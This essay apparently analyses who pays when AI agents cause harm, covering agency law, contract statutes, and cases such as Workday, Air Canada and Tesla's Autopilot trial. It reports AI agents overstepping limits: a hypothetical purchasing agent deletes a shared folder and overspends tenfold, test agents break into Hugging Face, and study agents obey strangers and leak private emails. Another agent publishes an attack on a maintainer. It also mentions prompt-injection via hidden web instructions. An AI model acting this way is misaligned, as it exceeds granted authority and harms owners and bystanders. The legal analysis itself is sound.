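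These chatbot cases are an imperfect guide to AI agents because the injured person was usually the user, whose own choices may have contributed to the harm. AI agents often harm strangers who never used them, and a defendant can't blame a stranger's decisions for what the agent did.

### The deleted folder

The firm that lost the shared folder in the paper case is such a stranger. Suppose the purchasing agent ran out of storage while saving the supplier's catalogue and deleted the folder to make room, which nobody at the employer or the software company had imagined it would do.

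The firm's best claim against the employer is that a program for buying paper didn't need permission to delete shared files. Without that permission the folder would have survived, and the danger of granting it was that someone would lose files. The agent's reason for deleting them is an incidental detail, like the rat. Against the software company, the firm would argue that a careful developer would have required approval for deletions by default, and the same analysis would apply. In California neither company could use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but both could argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, and each could blame the other.

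The employee asked for paper and set a limit, so it is hard to call them careless unless they knew the agent tended to delete things. The model developer is further removed from the harm and so harder to hold liable, as Anthropic would be in the PocketOS case, unless earlier incidents had shown that the model deleted files to free up space and the developer had done nothing about it.

The answer could change if the supplier's website had contained hidden instructions to delete files. The employer would then argue that an outsider's deliberate wrong broke the causal chain. But if the employer had given the agent control over shared folders and sent it to read unfamiliar websites, the risk of such an attack would have been one of the main reasons not to give it that control.

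The firm might still recover little. A court could treat the missing files as damaged property or as a purely financial loss, and the second view would make a negligence claim much harder. The companies would also ask why the firm had kept $200,000 worth of work in a shared folder without a backup.

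## Deciding whether the agent's acts bind the person it works for

When a company's purchasing clerk orders paper, agency law requires the company to pay for it. It also makes the company liable for a delivery driver's carelessness. AI agents now do some of the clerk's work, so courts have to decide how much of agency law to apply to them.

### What makes someone a legal agent

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a person is a legal agent only if they act for someone else, called the principal, under the principal's control, and both have agreed to the arrangement. A shop that sells paper to a company acts for itself, so it is not the company's agent. A buyer the company hires to find paper is its agent, because the buyer acts for the company and has to follow its instructions. The buyer is still an agent if the company gives very few instructions, as long as it has the right to give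 them.

An AI agent acts for somebody and takes instructions, but it can't meet the rest of the definition. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the Restatement requires an agent to be a person, meaning a human being, organisation, government or other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, add that software cannot consent to the relationship. The Restatement's drafters classed programs as instruments and thought that when a program malfunctions, the legal consequences for its user are the same as for any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer expected the malfunction.

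Treating an AI agent as a tool makes its user more responsible for the contracts it makes, and less responsible for the accidents it causes, than an employer would be for those of a human employee.

| Event | If a human employee did it | If an AI agent did it and counts as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| It buys more than it was told to | The employer can object that the employee had no authority | The order counts as the user's own, and the user can at most plead mistake |
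| It carelessly damages a stranger's property | The employer pays, even if the employer was careful | The stranger has to prove that some person or company was at fault, or find a rule of strict liability |

A court could still borrow agency rules by analogy, and much would depend on which ones it borrowed. The rules on authority would let a business refuse to honor some purchases its software made, but the rule on employees' wrongs would make it pay for damage the software caused, even if the business had tried to prevent that damage. Businesses would therefore prefer that courts borrow only the rules on authority.

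### Three routes to a binding contract

Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions, as the agent reasonably understands them. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant an urgent document that has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. They think the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service, because the document was urgent and the boss gave no other directions.

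A court could apply this test to software by asking how a reasonable assistant would have understood the same instructions, without having to determine what the program believed. The vaguer the instructions, the fewer actions the test rules out. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying what to sell or how. Under agency law, a principal who grants that much discretion has to accept reasonable uses of it, even those that turn out badly.

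Apparent authority protects outsiders, who usually can't see the principal's instructions to the agent. It exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Suppose a company makes someone its purchasing manager and pays for their orders for years, then privately forbids any order over $5,000. A supplier who hasn't heard about the limit can still hold the company to a larger order. The manager's assurances alone would not be enough to create apparent authority.

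Ratification binds a principal to a contract that an agent has already made without authority. A principal who learns the facts and then accepts the contract, or keeps its benefits, has the same obligations as if they had authorized it from the start. The principal has to accept the whole contract or none of it. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices and who honoured the quotes. Honouring them would have been ratification if the software had been a legal agent.

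If a human agent claims authority that they don't have, the outsider can usually sue the agent. An agent who hides that they are acting for someone else also becomes a party to the contract, which, as Desai and Riedl explain, gives agents a reason to tell outsiders whom they represent. These rules don't help a supplier who dealt with software, because there is no agent with money to sue. If a court let a business disown its AI agent's order for lack of authority, the supplier might have nobody else to claim from, which is a good reason not to apply the rules on authority to AI agents unchanged.

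### Statutes that make the order the user's own

Companies had to honour their computers' output long before AI agents existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to its computer's reinstatement of a lapsed policy. The court reasoned that a computer only follows the information and directions that people give it. That reasoning fits AI agents less well, but legislators have since adopted rules that don't rely on it.

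The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in every US state except New York, which has its own statute. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The drafters' comments describe the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

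Under Section 14, a contract may arise in this way, but not every automated order creates one. Ordinary contract law still governs the terms and most mistakes. However, UETA allows an individual to undo an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent offered no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. This rule covers only human errors, so it may help a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 into an automated shop, but not a business whose own AI agent makes the same mistake.

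The federal E-SIGN Act, passed in 2000, does less than UETA. It stops a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It does not define when an action is attributable, so a court has to look to other law.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A seller can therefore enforce an odd but believable order, but not one where the seller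 sees that the buyer's software has plainly gone wrong. This seems a better compromise than the rules on authority, because it protects the user without making honest sellers guess at the user's private instructions.

### The airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided whether an airline was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website said customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after their ticket was issued. Another page on the site said the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

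Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

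The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract, although people often cite the Air Canada case as proof that a chatbot's promises bind a company. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. The airline's argument would still have failed under agency law, since a company that puts a representative in front of customers is usually responsible for what that representative tells them about its fares.

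### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

A party trying to escape a bad contract often pleads mistake, and is much more likely to succeed if the other side knew about the mistake. When two programs trade, neither has knowledge in the legal sense, so a court has to find a person whose knowledge counts.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a computer program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's market data. Its system then automatically bought ether to close some customers' loan-financed positions. With too few orders to work from, B2C2's program sold the ether at its fallback price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

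The majority looked at the knowledge of the person who had programmed B2C2's software because the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same result. It asked whether the programmer had known that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and had meant to exploit that. The evidence showed that the programmer had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 in a disorderly market, so Quoine lost. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

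The majority's test fits AI agents poorly. Someone at B2C2 wrote the number 10 into the program, even though nobody there chose the moment of the sale. An AI agent that negotiates its own prices may have no such number, and a court would learn very little about a sale from what the developer was thinking during training months earlier. A court could still answer Mance's question, because it can consider what an imaginary trader would have thought of the deal, however the software arrived at it. His approach also resembles the UNCITRAL rule on surprises. But it would lead courts to cancel more trades, which would cause problems for people who rely on automated markets.

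### When an employer pays for a wrong

Respondeat superior, the most important agency rule for wrongs, makes employers liable for their employees' torts. One justification is that employers profit from the work and can guard or insure against its risks.

An employee's act is within the scope of employment if the employee is doing assigned work or is otherwise under the employer's control. It is outside the scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer at all. Lawyers call a small departure from the job a detour and a large one a frolic, a term that goes back to the English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834). A delivery driver who leaves the route to buy a sandwich is probably on a detour, so the employer is still liable for a crash, but one who takes the van to the seaside for the weekend is on a frolic.

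Unlike an employer, a homeowner who hires a plumber as an independent contractor doesn't control how the plumber works, and ordinarily isn't liable if the plumber carelessly floods a neighbour. There are exceptions, for example if the homeowner was careless in choosing the plumber. In US law, the main test for distinguishing an employee from an independent contractor is whether the hirer has the right to control the manner and means of the work.

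Treating an AI agent as a contractor would lead to a bad result, even though an agent that chooses its own steps might look like one on this test. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators could then escape liability by failing to control their software. The plumber's client can be let off partly because the neighbour can sue the plumber, who has a business and often insurance. An AI agent has neither, so if its operator were let off too, the neighbour would get nothing.

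It is also hard to tell when an AI agent is on a frolic. Kolt recalls that in 2000 the law professor Margaret Jane Radin wrote that a computer would never go on one "except in science fiction". The agents that broke into Hugging Face strayed far from what OpenAI expected, but they were trying to do well on the test that OpenAI had given them. If they were employees, this would look like assigned work done by a forbidden method, for which employers are often liable. The same applies to a purchasing agent that deletes a folder to make room for a catalogue.

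When an AI agent follows hidden instructions on a stranger's web page, its conduct is closer to a frolic, because it temporarily serves the attacker. But the agent has no private purpose, which is what courts usually look for. Cheong, Hua and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that respondeat superior doesn't fit, because courts decide whether an act falls within the scope of employment by looking at human failings such as drunkenness, tiredness and personal motives.

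*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) suggests a way to decide liability without considering the agent's motives. A drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the dry dock that held it, flooding the dock. He was not serving the government, but the court made the government pay because damage by returning sailors was a characteristic risk of its activity. A court could likewise ask whether the harm an AI agent caused was a characteristic risk of using one. But getting tricked, misreading instructions and taking shortcuts are all characteristic risks of AI agents, so a deployer would pay for nearly everything. That would be close to strict liability, and a court may well prefer to leave such a large change to legislators.

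### Workday as the employers' agent

A software company, unlike its software, is a legal person and can be a legal agent. The main test of this idea is *Mobley v. Workday*, which *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) analyses in detail. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. Every application failed, many within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

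Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording. Mobley argues that the employers made Workday their agent by handing it part of their hiring. He wants to use agency law to hold the agent itself liable, so he doesn't need to bind the principals, as a party in a contract case would.

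In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him continue with claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Taking the allegations as true, she thought Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria mechanically, since it recommended some applicants and rejected others. She also found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes giving a task to a person from giving it to an automated system.

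The hard part of the theory is showing that Workday works under the employer's control, since the employer can't see Workday's scoring rules. Chang answers that a principal needs only the right to control its agent, even if it never uses that right. An employer can end the contract, switch features off, check the results and overrule a rejection. Mobley also doesn't have to show that Workday is like an employee. A lawyer in private practice, for example, is an independent contractor but still acts as the client's agent. The statute also covers "any agent".

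Chang's answer is a little too broad. Customers of almost any online service can cancel it and change its settings, but nobody thinks this makes a spreadsheet company their agent. The theory needs a further limit, which Chang bases on how much the software influences the decision. A supplier that only stores applications in a database would not be an agent, while one that ranks and rejects applicants could be. If higher courts accept that distinction, the theory could apply beyond hiring, to any statute that covers agents and any supplier whose software makes choices for its customers.

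The case is still far from a final answer, and the rulings so far allow it to go on without establishing that Workday discriminated against anyone or was the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. The judge disagreed, and in late March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks commentators made too much of a March 6 ruling that changed little. Mobley's separate request to certify a class was still pending in February, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In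 AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law.

### What scholars want from agency law

Few scholars propose to apply agency law to AI agents unchanged. Kolt uses it mainly as a guide to what goes wrong when people delegate. Agents know things their principals don't, they have to interpret vague instructions, their loyalties may be divided, and they pass work on to others. Kolt is less hopeful about the traditional remedies, because a bonus or a threat of dismissal has no effect on software, and people struggle to monitor something that works much faster than they do. Kolt also notes that AI agents often fail through incompetence, whereas agency law deals mostly with selfishness.

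Kolt does think one of the Restatement's tort rules could be a model for a rule covering the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under the Restatement's rule, a principal is liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. But Kolt doubts whether the usual limit to foreseeable harm suits software that behaves so unpredictably.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic, because they would treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Much online trade runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software make requests to another's on fixed terms. A shop could design its API to reject any order that doesn't identify the buyer and prove the AI agent's spending limit. A supplier dealing with a human agent lacks this protection and has to rely on the agent's honesty. Desai and Riedl also think people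 who fear runaway purchases overlook that a sale needs the seller's cooperation.

That last argument is too optimistic. Perplexity's Comet shopped on Amazon through ordinary web pages, without identifying itself and against Amazon's wishes. A seller who profits from a large order also has little reason to ask whether the buyer's software was supposed to place it. The proposal would work best if sellers had something to lose by not checking, as they would under the UNCITRAL rule on surprises.

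Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks the tools to deal with developers who invisibly steer a user's AI agent. Agency law has rules for an agent with two principals, but they assume that everyone can tell who the principals are. Lee would adapt agency law to this problem rather than abandon it.

Cheong and colleagues see a more basic problem. Agency law expects one agent who is loyal to one principal, but the companies that train, host and package a model all shape what an AI agent does. They cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Complete loyalty to the user would also be dangerous, because the software would ignore its developer's safety rules whenever the user wanted. AI agents also can't reliably report what they have done or predict what a job will cost. In one study Cheong and colleagues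 cite, the amount of text a model processed, which determines the price, varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same coding task.

*Agents Aren't Agents* describes an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches novels to publishers. The software can't be the author's legal agent, or even a subagent, because a subagent has to be personally liable to the author. The only plausible agent is LitAI itself, which would then be fully responsible for what its software does. This is close to Mobley's theory about Workday.

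The evidence of disloyalty and unreliability is a good reason for users to be careful about what they delegate, but it matters less to whether a contract binds them. Human agents also lie, take bribes and misunderstand, and their principals often have to honour the resulting contracts because the outsider had no way of knowing. The doctrine of apparent authority protects such outsiders from the principal's choice of agent, and it is separate from the duties of loyalty, which protect the principal from the agent.

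### Agents that obey strangers

Agency law also assumes that an agent knows who the principal is. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in conditions where they could easily mistake someone else for the principal. They gave six agents email accounts, file storage, a chat service and the ability to run commands on their own virtual computers. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, who configured it and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

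The agents often did what people other than their owners asked. Two of them listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner, even when the requests had no obvious purpose. Another gave a list of 124 emails to a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry, and then the full text of nine emails unrelated to that person. A fourth refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but handed over the complete email that contained it, along with bank and medical details.

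In the oddest case, a researcher told an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it wiped its own email setup. The owner lost the use of the agent's email and had to repair it, but the message remained on the mail provider's server.

The agents did refuse some requests. One treated a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process. Shapira and colleagues looked for possible failures and did not try to measure how often they occur. They also gave the agents far more freedom than a cautious business would. The study shows that an AI agent can handle a stranger's request much like its owner's, but it can't show how a typical commercial product behaves.

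A stranger's request gives an AI agent no actual authority, because the owner has said nothing about it. The stranger can't rely on apparent authority either, because the stranger knows the owner didn't give the order. The question is harder when the contract is with an innocent supplier. Suppose a stranger persuades a company's AI agent to order furniture, and the supplier sees a normal order from the company's account. The company would say that somebody hijacked its tool, much as a thief might forge its signature on a cheque. But under US law, people can't object to a forged cheque that someone paid in good faith if their own carelessness substantially contributed to the forgery. A court could reasonably treat a company the same way if its purchasing agent follows instructions from anyone who sends it a message.

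### The $50,000 order

In the paper case, the employee told the purchasing agent to spend up to $5,000, and it ordered $50,000 of paper to qualify for a discount. By analogy with a human clerk, it had no actual authority to do this. Unlike the assistant who chose FedEx, it had a budget, and nobody could reasonably read $5,000 as permission to spend ten times as much. The employer might have a weaker case if its own settings let the software spend $60,000 and the $5,000 limit appeared only in the employee's message, because the supplier could then argue that the employer had authorized the larger amount.

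Apparent authority depends on what the employer led the supplier to believe. The supplier had never dealt with this employer, so it had no earlier orders to rely on. It could argue that the employer gave the AI agent its company name and means of payment and let it use suppliers' websites freely. That might be enough for an ordinary purchase. For a first order of $50,000, a court could expect the supplier to check with somebody, particularly if the employer is a small firm that could not use that much paper even over several years. The supplier would have a much better claim if it had already filled several orders of that size for this employer.

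The employer could also lose by ratification. If its managers learn what happened and then use or resell the paper, the employer has accepted the contract. It can't keep $5,000 worth at the bulk price and return the rest unless the supplier agrees. The managers should reject the order as soon as they discover it.

This assumes that a court applies the rules on authority. If it instead follows UETA and treats the AI agent as the employer's tool, the order is the employer's own and the private limit of $5,000 is irrelevant to the supplier. The employer would have to plead mistake and show that the supplier had reason to know of the error or that enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. The UNCITRAL rule would lead to a similar argument about what the supplier should have noticed. The supplier would probably win under either approach, because a bulk order from a buyer who wants a bulk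 discount doesn't look like a malfunction.

Even if the supplier wins, it might not recover $50,000. If the employer cancels the same afternoon, before the paper has left the warehouse, the supplier can sell the paper to someone else, and its damages may be little more than the profit it lost on the sale.

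## Dividing the loss among developer, deployer and user

The firm that lost its shared folder in the paper case could have good claims against several parties. Suppose a jury puts 30% of the fault on the software company that built the purchasing agent, 60% on the employer that let the agent delete shared files, and 10% on the employee, who had heard that the agent sometimes deleted things. Their shares of the $200,000 loss would be $60,000, $120,000 and $20,000. The amount each party actually pays depends on state law, the parties' contracts and who has money.

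### Rules for sharing a loss

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of responsibility, and the court reduces the award by the plaintiff's percentage. If the jury thought the firm was 20% to blame for keeping no backup, the firm could recover at most $160,000. California allows a claim even when the plaintiff was mostly at fault. Many states bar the claim once the plaintiff's share passes half, and a few, including Alabama and Virginia, generally bar it if the plaintiff was at fault at all.

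Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, juries consider how aware each party was of the risk it created and how closely its conduct is connected to the harm. No formula turns these factors into percentages, so it is hard to predict how a jury would compare a careless default setting with a careless grant of access.

Joint and several liability lets the plaintiff collect the whole award from any liable defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can then seek contribution, which is partial reimbursement from the others. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share. States often mix the two rules. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Florida uses several-only liability in most negligence cases. Indemnity shifts a payment from one party to another, usually because a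 contract requires it.

The employer would normally be liable for the employee's share too, because respondeat superior makes employers liable for their employees' carelessness at work. The firm could then collect $140,000 from the employer and would have little reason to pursue the employee.

### When the deployer can't pay

If the employer is insolvent, its $120,000 has to come from somebody else, or the firm has to go without it.

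| Rule | Software company pays | Employee pays | Firm is left without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $150,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Several-only liability | $60,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Joint liability only for defendants at least 50% at fault | $60,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |

In the first row, the two remaining defendants split the employer's share three to one, in proportion to their own percentages of fault. Few employees could pay $50,000, so the software company might have to pay the full $200,000 even though it was only 30% at fault.

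Some states instead spread the missing share over everyone at fault, including the plaintiff. Suppose the jury had assigned 20% of the fault to the firm for having no backup and divided the other 80% in the same proportions as before. The firm would then bear about $77,000 of its loss, compared with $40,000 under joint and several liability and $136,000 under several-only liability.

When one defendant can't pay its share of the damages, joint and several liability makes the others cover it. Companies call this unfair because the richest defendant pays for other people's mistakes, but otherwise the loss falls on the victim, who may have done nothing wrong. The choice could matter a great deal for AI agents, because many deployers are small businesses and some developers are among the richest companies in the world. Joint and several liability would give developers a reason to check whether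 their customers can pay for accidents, or to require them to carry insurance.

### What a capped indemnity changes

Now suppose the employer is solvent and has a contract with the software company. The software company promises to reimburse the employer for the software company's share of any claim, up to $10,000.

Under joint and several liability, the firm could collect all $200,000 from the employer. Without the cap, the employer could recover $60,000 from the software company and would bear the remaining $140,000. With the cap, the employer could recover only $10,000 and would bear $190,000, so the cap shifts $50,000 of the loss from the developer to its customer.

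The firm never signed that contract, so the cap does not limit what it can collect. If the firm sues the software company directly, the company owes $60,000 under several-only liability and as much as $200,000 under joint and several liability. The cap does little to protect the software company if the employer goes bankrupt, because the firm will sue the software company instead.

### A driver and a carmaker

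In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility between a driver and Tesla, which makes Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

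The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job, but testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again.

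According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

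In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, puts the full compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its 33% share, which Insurance Journal (2026) reports as $19.5 million and $23.1 million. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed most or all of the $129 million, depending on how the court credited McGee's earlier settlement.

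The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. These make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

The victims were bystanders, which may have influenced the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver on the plaintiffs' side had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla. Third parties harmed by AI agents are in a similar position to Benavides Leon and Angulo. But McGee's 67% share is a poor guide to what a jury would assign to the user of an AI agent, because McGee had a legal duty to watch the road, while people buy AI agents partly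 so that they don't have to watch them.

#### The missing crash data

The plaintiffs spent years trying to get a "collision snapshot", a record of what the car's cameras had detected, which Tesla said it did not have. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the car sent this record to Tesla's servers right after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot from the car's Autopilot computer and found confirmation that Tesla had received it.

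The record showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. The plaintiffs said the record proved that the car had failed to warn McGee, while Tesla said it proved that he would have had time to react if he had been watching.

Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that evidence about the data had turned the jury against the company. That may well be true, so the 33% could partly reflect what the jurors thought of Tesla's conduct after the crash.

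#### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The company argues that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. The Chamber of Commerce, supporting Tesla, calls such verdicts an "innovation tax" that will lead manufacturers to leave out new safety features.

Tesla's causation argument has some force, because the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. The Chamber's argument is weaker against the claim about unsuitable roads, because Tesla had already decided where drivers should use the steering feature and the plaintiffs wanted the car to enforce that decision.

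Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in summer 2026.

### Sorting cases by who planned the harmful step

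Jurors in the Tesla case had to compare a driver's conduct with a product's design without much of a method. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes one for cases involving AI agents. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan together, and sorts each harmful step by how the software's action related to the person's plan.

| Type | Who planned what | Doctrine | Likely payer |
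|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The developer if the tool is defective, otherwise usually the user |
| Joint planning, where the software carries out a person's goal | The person chooses the goal and the software chooses the means | The test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer that left risky means open, or a user who approved them |
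| Joint planning, where a person carries out the software's advice | The software recommends and the person acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional who failed to check, or a developer that hid the uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The software pursues an aim that nobody gave it | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

Yao distinguishes joint planning from drift by checking whether a chain of steps connects the user's goal to the harm. If one does, even a forbidden step counts as joint planning.

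One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't afford that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats this as joint planning, because the sponsorship was a way of getting him to Davos. Deleting the shared folder would also be joint planning, because the agent did it to make room for a catalogue it was using to buy paper.

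*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) fits the table better. The lawyers followed ChatGPT's advice without checking it and filed a brief citing court decisions that the software had invented. The judge sanctioned them.

Another incident doesn't fit a single type. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. Yao classifies the original instruction as joint planning, the writing of the attack as a move towards drift, and the publication as joint planning again, because blogging was part of the job. But someone could also see the attack as a misguided way of getting the code accepted, in which case there was no drift. The classification affects who pays, because drift removes the user's liability completely. Users would therefore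 have reason to argue for drift, and developers for joint planning.

Yao bases the example of drift on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but that case is no clearer. A companion chatbot has no task with a definite end, so it is hard to tell when it has abandoned the user's goal. The case also settled before any court decided how the conversations went wrong.

The doctrines alone don't require these parties to pay, either. Nobody can sue an AI agent as they could a human contractor, so Yao makes the developer pay in its place, which is a new rule. An employee's frolic frees the employer from liability but doesn't make anyone else strictly liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* also objects that respondeat superior applies only when the employee has committed a tort, and that an AI agent currently has no legal duties to breach.

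Yao's scheme is more useful for investigating an incident. It would help a jury assign each party a percentage of the fault under ordinary comparative fault rules to know at which step the software departed from the user's plan and who could have stopped it there.

### When software is a product

A victim who can prove that a product was defective may not have to prove carelessness at all.

US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The Restatement's definition covers tangible goods and other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after readers ate poisonous mushrooms, but suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm judges used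 in bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because nobody distributed it commercially.

Recent cases have been better for plaintiffs. In *Garcia*, the judge accepted that a chatbot app could be a product for claims about its design, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes this as part of a significant shift in judicial thinking. In 2023, a federal judge in California had asked whether each feature of social media platforms, such as parental controls, resembled a tangible product, rather than classifying the platforms as a whole.

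AI agents should fit this approach fairly well. Courts have been reluctant to treat ideas or expression as products, but the complaint about a deleted folder is mostly about what the software did.

Calling software a product doesn't guarantee that the developer will pay. The Chamber explains that Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. One compares the product with what an ordinary consumer would expect. The other, which comes close to negligence, requires a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The firm with the lost folder could point to a version of the purchasing agent that asks for confirmation before deleting files. It would also have to persuade the court that the files were property, because product liability usually doesn't cover purely financial losses.

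### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive establishes that software is a product. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. They cover AI systems and software that people use online, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

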